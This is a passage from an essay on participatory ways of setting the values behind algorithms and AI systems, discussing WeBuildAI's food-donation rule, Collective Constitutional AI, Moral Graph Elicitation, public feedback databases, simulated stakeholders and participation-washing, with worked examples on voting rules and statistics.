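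In *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), Friedman's team pointed a camera at a university plaza and showed the live picture on a large screen in an office above it. The researchers surveyed 750 people as they walked through the plaza, whom an ordinary user test would have left out in favor of the people in the office, and interviewed 120 people in a second study. Most wanted some privacy even in a public place, and more women than men were concerned.

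The designers still had to decide whether to remove the camera, blur the faces or put up a sign. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) raises the same problem about a version of the method for designing algorithms, which Haiyi Zhu and others had tried on Wikipedia software. That version has five steps, from understanding the stakeholders to evaluating the algorithm's acceptance, accuracy and impact, but the designers interpret what people said and make the trade-offs. Lee and colleagues wanted participants to specify the algorithm's rule themselves.

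### A rule for sharing out food

Researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Its dispatchers chose a charity for each donation, often the most convenient one, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more evenly, but sending food to needier places could mean longer drives.

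Over a year, 23 participants helped to build the rule. They were donors, volunteers, charity staff and the nonprofit's own employees. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented charities should get a donation. The charities differed in eight ways, such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last delivery. From the answers, software estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor:

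score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + … + β₈ × weeks since last donation

Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then chose between it and the rule that the software had learned. Ten preferred the learned rule, and five preferred their own.

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the charities, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. In each ranking of *m* charities, the one in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. All but one participant thought voting power should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of it to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

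An invented case with three food pantries shows how the rule behaves:

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's staff | 46 | Nearby pantry | Large pantry | Pantry in a poor area |
| Everyone else | 54 | Pantry in a poor area | Nearby pantry | Large pantry |

The nearby pantry gets 46 × 2 + 54 = 146 points, and the one in the poor area gets 54 × 2 = 108. The nearby pantry wins because nobody ranked it last, although the other ranks higher in 54 of the 100 votes. This scoring is a reasonable way to find a choice most people can accept, but it means the staff could block a pantry by ranking it low.

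Lee and colleagues tested the finished rule in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every charity gets the same amount and 100 when one gets everything, was 68 under the dispatchers, 42 under the rule and 32 when charities were chosen at random. Under the rule, the median poverty rate in the areas that received food was 21.6% rather than the dispatchers' 18.3%, and the median trip was 5.5 miles rather than 6.15. The simulation can't show whether the charities would have accepted the food.

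The people who ate the food had no vote, and charity staff represented their interests instead. The researchers explained that these people knew little about how the food reached them and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. The second reason is a real obstacle, but the first is weaker, because someone can know whether she would rather have bread every week or meat once a month without knowing how it reaches her.

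The nonprofit now uses a simpler tool. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the software removes charities that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while. The software leaves out local food insecurity because the data are patchy. The platform credits the research partnership with identifying the important factors but doesn't mention individual models or votes. Lee's group is still exploring how to extend the original method to more places, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*.

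### A constitution chosen by vote

Asking people how a general-purpose chatbot should behave is harder than asking them about a food charity with a few hundred recipients and one kind of decision, because the chatbot could face almost any situation. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, using Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic uses. In this method, a model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and training then makes answers like that more likely. Normally the company writes the principles, which together form the model's constitution.

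The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. On Polis, an online discussion platform, participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

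Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The score for a statement *s*, which the paper calls group-aware consensus, was

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The researchers kept the statements that scored above about 0.72. This gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

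*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. Suppose group A makes up two thirds of the participants and 95% of it agrees with a statement, while only half of group B does. Overall, 80% agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.48, so the statement fails. Now suppose everyone agrees except 5% of the participants, all of them in group A. Agreement in group A is then 92.5%, so the score is 0.925 and the statement passes easily. The formula protects a minority that is large enough to form its own voting group. It would not protect older patients who share one objection but otherwise vote like everybody else, because they would not form such a group.

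The format also excluded some concerns. The researchers removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution can't give a model that ability. They would presumably also have removed the patient's wish for a human listener, because choosing between two chatbot answers can't provide one.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a standard test of social bias, the public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which the public's principles mention and the company's don't. Human raters slightly preferred the company's version for harmlessness, by a margin that amounts to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the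 result.)

None of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles. It tested this and found that its models followed principles about what to avoid fairly well but struggled with principles about what to do. More than half of the public's principles were about what to do, so the public's constitution may be harder to put into practice than the company's.

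*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared only about half of their ideas, yet Anthropic adopted just one of the public's principles, on disability rights, in its later models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. In a similar OpenAI exercise in 2025, *Collective alignment*, about a thousand people from several countries judged chatbot answers. OpenAI compared their judgments with its rules for model behaviour, and its staff decided which disagreements justified a change.

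### From slogans to a moral graph

Statements may win broad agreement because they are vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example of a principle from the public constitution that tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities". The paper proposes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method of asking people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice.

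The study involved 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three messages. The messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participants. If somebody replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about a choice they had made, or about someone they admired, and what mattered in that choice. It then drafted a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card on the abortion question was about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda.

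GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a person moved from one card's value to another's. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To choose the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages. In a simplified version, each value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its total along its arrow. Suppose that participants consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A:

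- B = 1
- A = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85
- D = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57

A and D each have one arrow pointing to them, so a simple count would tie them. PageRank ranks D first because the value pointing to D has support of its own.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had ranked it below another. These ratings were higher than in two Polis exercises the researchers ran for comparison. A card called "Informed Autonomy" also rose in the ranking as more people took part. It was the most common card among women who had considered an abortion, so the method may bring out the views of people with relevant experience without selecting them first. The evidence is thin, though, because only 22% of the 60 conversations with these women produced this card, which is about 13 people.

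The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and a good writer could probably do that for a change in either direction. Showing some participants a story with the opposite change would have helped separate their judgment from the effect of GPT-4's storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

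The three did not train a model on the graph, so their paper can't show whether people would like the resulting model. They have since widened the project in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which argues that institutions, as well as AI systems, need better ways to represent what people value.

### Learning from people during use

All these methods involve asking people about their values before the system is in use. But people may not notice that they value something until a system's behaviour conflicts with it. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) therefore want users to help shape a model's behaviour as they use it. They asked 12 researchers from their own academic networks to keep a two-week diary of moments when a language model's response didn't fit the situation. The participants then joined one of four workshops, where they discussed which values had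 been at risk and designed ways to respond, using pictures and interface parts such as sliders.

Participants described these moments as surprising answers, failures at the task or breaches of social expectations, and seldom as ethical violations. They only later connected them to values such as research integrity or sustainability. Some wanted controls for adjusting the model or understanding its behaviour. Others thought that deliberately not using it could be the right response, though a company would probably record this only as a lost customer. The workshops produced ideas rather than a working system, and all the participants were users. The triage patient doesn't use the software that affects her, so she can't adjust it or choose to stop using it.

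In *Who is the public?*, a blog post written after a workshop at Berkeley, Jessica Dai (2026) argues that people have important things to say about their experience of AI but that decision makers rarely listen. Because decision makers do pay attention to evaluations, she wants to turn public feedback into evaluations.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), by Dai and three colleagues, shows one way to do this. People report bad experiences to a database, and as the reports arrive, a statistical test checks whether any group is sending more than its share. On records of mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the test identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that first revealed the problem.

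The test depends on who reports. If a group has *n* members, a share *h* of them are harmed, and a share *r* of those harmed send a report, the expected number of reports is

*n* × *h* × *r*

Suppose the triage software ranks 40 of 1,000 older patients too low, and 10% of them report it. It also ranks 20 of 1,000 younger patients too low, and 30% of them report it. The older patients suffer twice as many errors but send only 4 reports, while the younger patients send 6. Dai and her co-authors set out the conditions under which reports reveal real differences in harm.

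Somebody also has to read the reports. At 412 Food Rescue, a language model now sorts volunteers' comments and suggests which donors and charities to contact. *RescueLens* (2025) found that the model caught 96% of the problems volunteers had raised, although 29% of what it flagged was not a problem. The model also let staff concentrate on the 0.5% of donors who accounted for more than 30% of the problems. This suggests that feedback can change how an organisation works, at least when the organisation receiving it also runs the service. But the comments come from the drivers, and the people who eat the food are again missing.

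Counting complaints is not enough to measure some concerns. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes six stages for turning what people care about into something evaluators can measure. In its hypothetical example, teachers and school leaders worry that a classroom chatbot will make people stop thinking for themselves. The evaluators name this concern "over-reliance" and choose signs of it to look for, such as teachers checking the chatbot's material less often. They then observe classes and keep monitoring afterwards. A hospital could do the same with "not being heard", perhaps by recording how often nurses ask a second question. It would also have to ask patients whether they felt heard, because a nurse can ask a second question without listening to the answer.

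### Language models as stand-ins

All this takes time and money, and a vendor may be tempted to have a language model simulate the patients instead. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind. GPT-4o listed the people whom a product would affect, such as surgeons, patients and family members for a tool that decides who needs surgery. A language model then judged which risks mattered to each of them. The researchers counted a conflict whenever two of these simulated stakeholders disagreed about a risk. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detector, 10 of 47 for the surgery tool and 14 of 25 for a self-driving car.

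These numbers are hard to interpret even as a description of the model's behaviour. The researchers reworded each stakeholder's description in six ways and counted a risk only if the model named it for every wording that produced any risks. Suppose that nine stakeholders have identical views, and that the model has a 95% chance of naming a particular risk for each wording. The chance that it names the risk for all six wordings of one stakeholder's description is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. The chance that it does so for all nine stakeholders is about 0.06, so the system would report a conflict about 94% of the time even though nobody disagreed.

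No real patient, surgeon or relative checked the answers. Other researchers have compared simulated people with real ones, and the results depend on how much information the model has about the person. The most encouraging study is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered a long social survey as each person. Its answers matched the real ones 69% of the time. The participants matched their own answers 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. When given only a person's demographic details, it did about 71% as well as the participants.

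A vendor that simulates people without interviewing them has only demographic details to work from. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer political questions as thousands of invented Americans. The average answers were close to those in a real national survey, but they varied too little, and the relationships between people's traits and their opinions were often wrong. The same prompt also gave different results three months later. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found a problem that is more troubling for anyone who wants to represent a minority. They compared four models with 3,200 people and found that a model asked to speak as a member of a group often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members.

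All of these studies used older models, and newer ones may do better. Simulation is already useful for listing who might be affected. GPT-4o listed family members, and a vendor that might well have forgotten people like the patient's daughter could then talk to some of them. But if people who bear a risk should have a say in it, as Hansson argues, then even a perfect simulation falls short, because predicting what the patient would say doesn't give the patient a say in the decision.

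### Who counts as the public

Real participants can also fail to represent the people a system affects. Dai discusses several definitions of "the public", including a product's users, people who answer studies and polls, and anyone who chooses to send a report. Users' conversations show how people really behave, but they leave out non-users whom the system affects. Researchers can ask more detailed questions in studies, but they only reach people who accept the pay. Dai notes that academic studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states.

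Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because participants in a pilot had given unusable answers. This removed people whom AI may affect without their knowledge. The researchers also couldn't balance their sample by race, because the recruitment company didn't track it. In the food project, nearly everyone who helped build the rule was white.

Peter and Devlin object that general principles miss differences between uses, and they want developers to ask the people involved in a specific use. For the triage assistant, forty recent patients and their relatives would probably be more useful than a nationally representative sample of a thousand Americans, most of whom would never use that hospital's emergency department. The smaller group would need to include people who rarely complain.

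### Whether the answers stay the same

Even the right people may give different answers about their values on different days. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024) that values aren't fixed in advance. Two people can both value fairness but mean different things by it, and one person can rank it above speed in one situation and below it in another.

In the food project, one of the nonprofit's employees focused on travel time when she chose between pairs of charities, because the questions reminded her of daily work. When she wrote a rule by hand, she favoured poorer areas. She finally kept the model learned from her choices because she thought that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The manager of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule instead. It predicted only 76% of his choices, compared with 90% for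 the learned model, but he thought that policy should follow principles. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found something similar with gambling in 1971. Many people chose the bet with the better chance of winning, yet put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

People may have real values even when their answers change. In Park's study, most answers stayed the same for two weeks, and some changes of mind are improvements. One volunteer in the food project noticed that she had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. But a hospital shouldn't rely on a single questionnaire. The patient may want a human listener when she thinks about triage at home, and want only speed when she is in pain. The hospital could ask her about both situations, and ask again a week after her visit, when she knows how the wait felt.

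### When people disagree

The four methods handle disagreement differently, and all of them leave some of it for somebody else to settle.

| Method | What happens to a disagreement | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Value-sensitive design | Designers weigh what people told them | Nearly everything |
| WeBuildAI | A weighted vote ranks the options | A dispatcher picks from the top twelve |
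| Collective Constitutional AI | A statement fails if either voting group mostly rejects it | What to do when two accepted principles conflict |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Participants look for a value that both sides consider wiser | About 4% of comparisons, which the graph omits |

Collective Constitutional AI leaves the most important conflicts to the model. Participants may agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but the constitution doesn't specify how to weigh the two when the chatbot is talking to a frightened patient. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by making people choose between charities, so every answer involved a trade-off. The moral graph also handles conflicts better, since it ties each comparison to a situation. But the paper that introduced it acknowledges that it can't resolve conflicts in which one side has to lose, such as the one between a human listener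 and a faster queue.

Showing people where they disagree can help, although it doesn't always make them happier. One employee of the food nonprofit learned that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. But a volunteer who saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food reasonably lost some of her trust in the organisation.

### Consultation without power

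An organisation can ask the right people, record their answers accurately and then ignore them. Peter and Devlin borrow the term "participation-washing" for projects that look inclusive but give communities no real influence. They classify Collective Constitutional AI and several similar projects as consultative, meaning that people provide input but the developer decides what to do with it. Their main example is Anthropic's adoption of a single public principle.

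Consultation can still be useful. That one principle may have improved many conversations with disabled people, and Amsterdam's council got the city to stop using applicants' age. Developers also have good reasons not to promise to obey every vote, since a majority could approve a dangerous or illegal principle. But participants should know in advance how much influence they will have. Huang and colleagues told their participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, which was true of the research model but mostly untrue of Anthropic's products.

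Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) observe in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that institutions often govern technology from the top down and only react to problems, which leaves marginalised communities little power until after the harm has happened. They looked for alternatives in Detroit's food sovereignty movement, whose members want communities to control their own food supply, and held workshops there on how to anticipate a technology's effects.

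The triage hospital could give its patients limited power over the triage software. Before signing the contract, it could set up a paid panel of patients and relatives, let them choose three questions that the vendor must answer with test results, and promise to publish its reasons if it goes ahead against their advice. It could also let the panel suspend the software until the hospital's board has heard the members' objections. The panel might still vote against the patient who wants a human listener, because other patients prefer a shorter wait.
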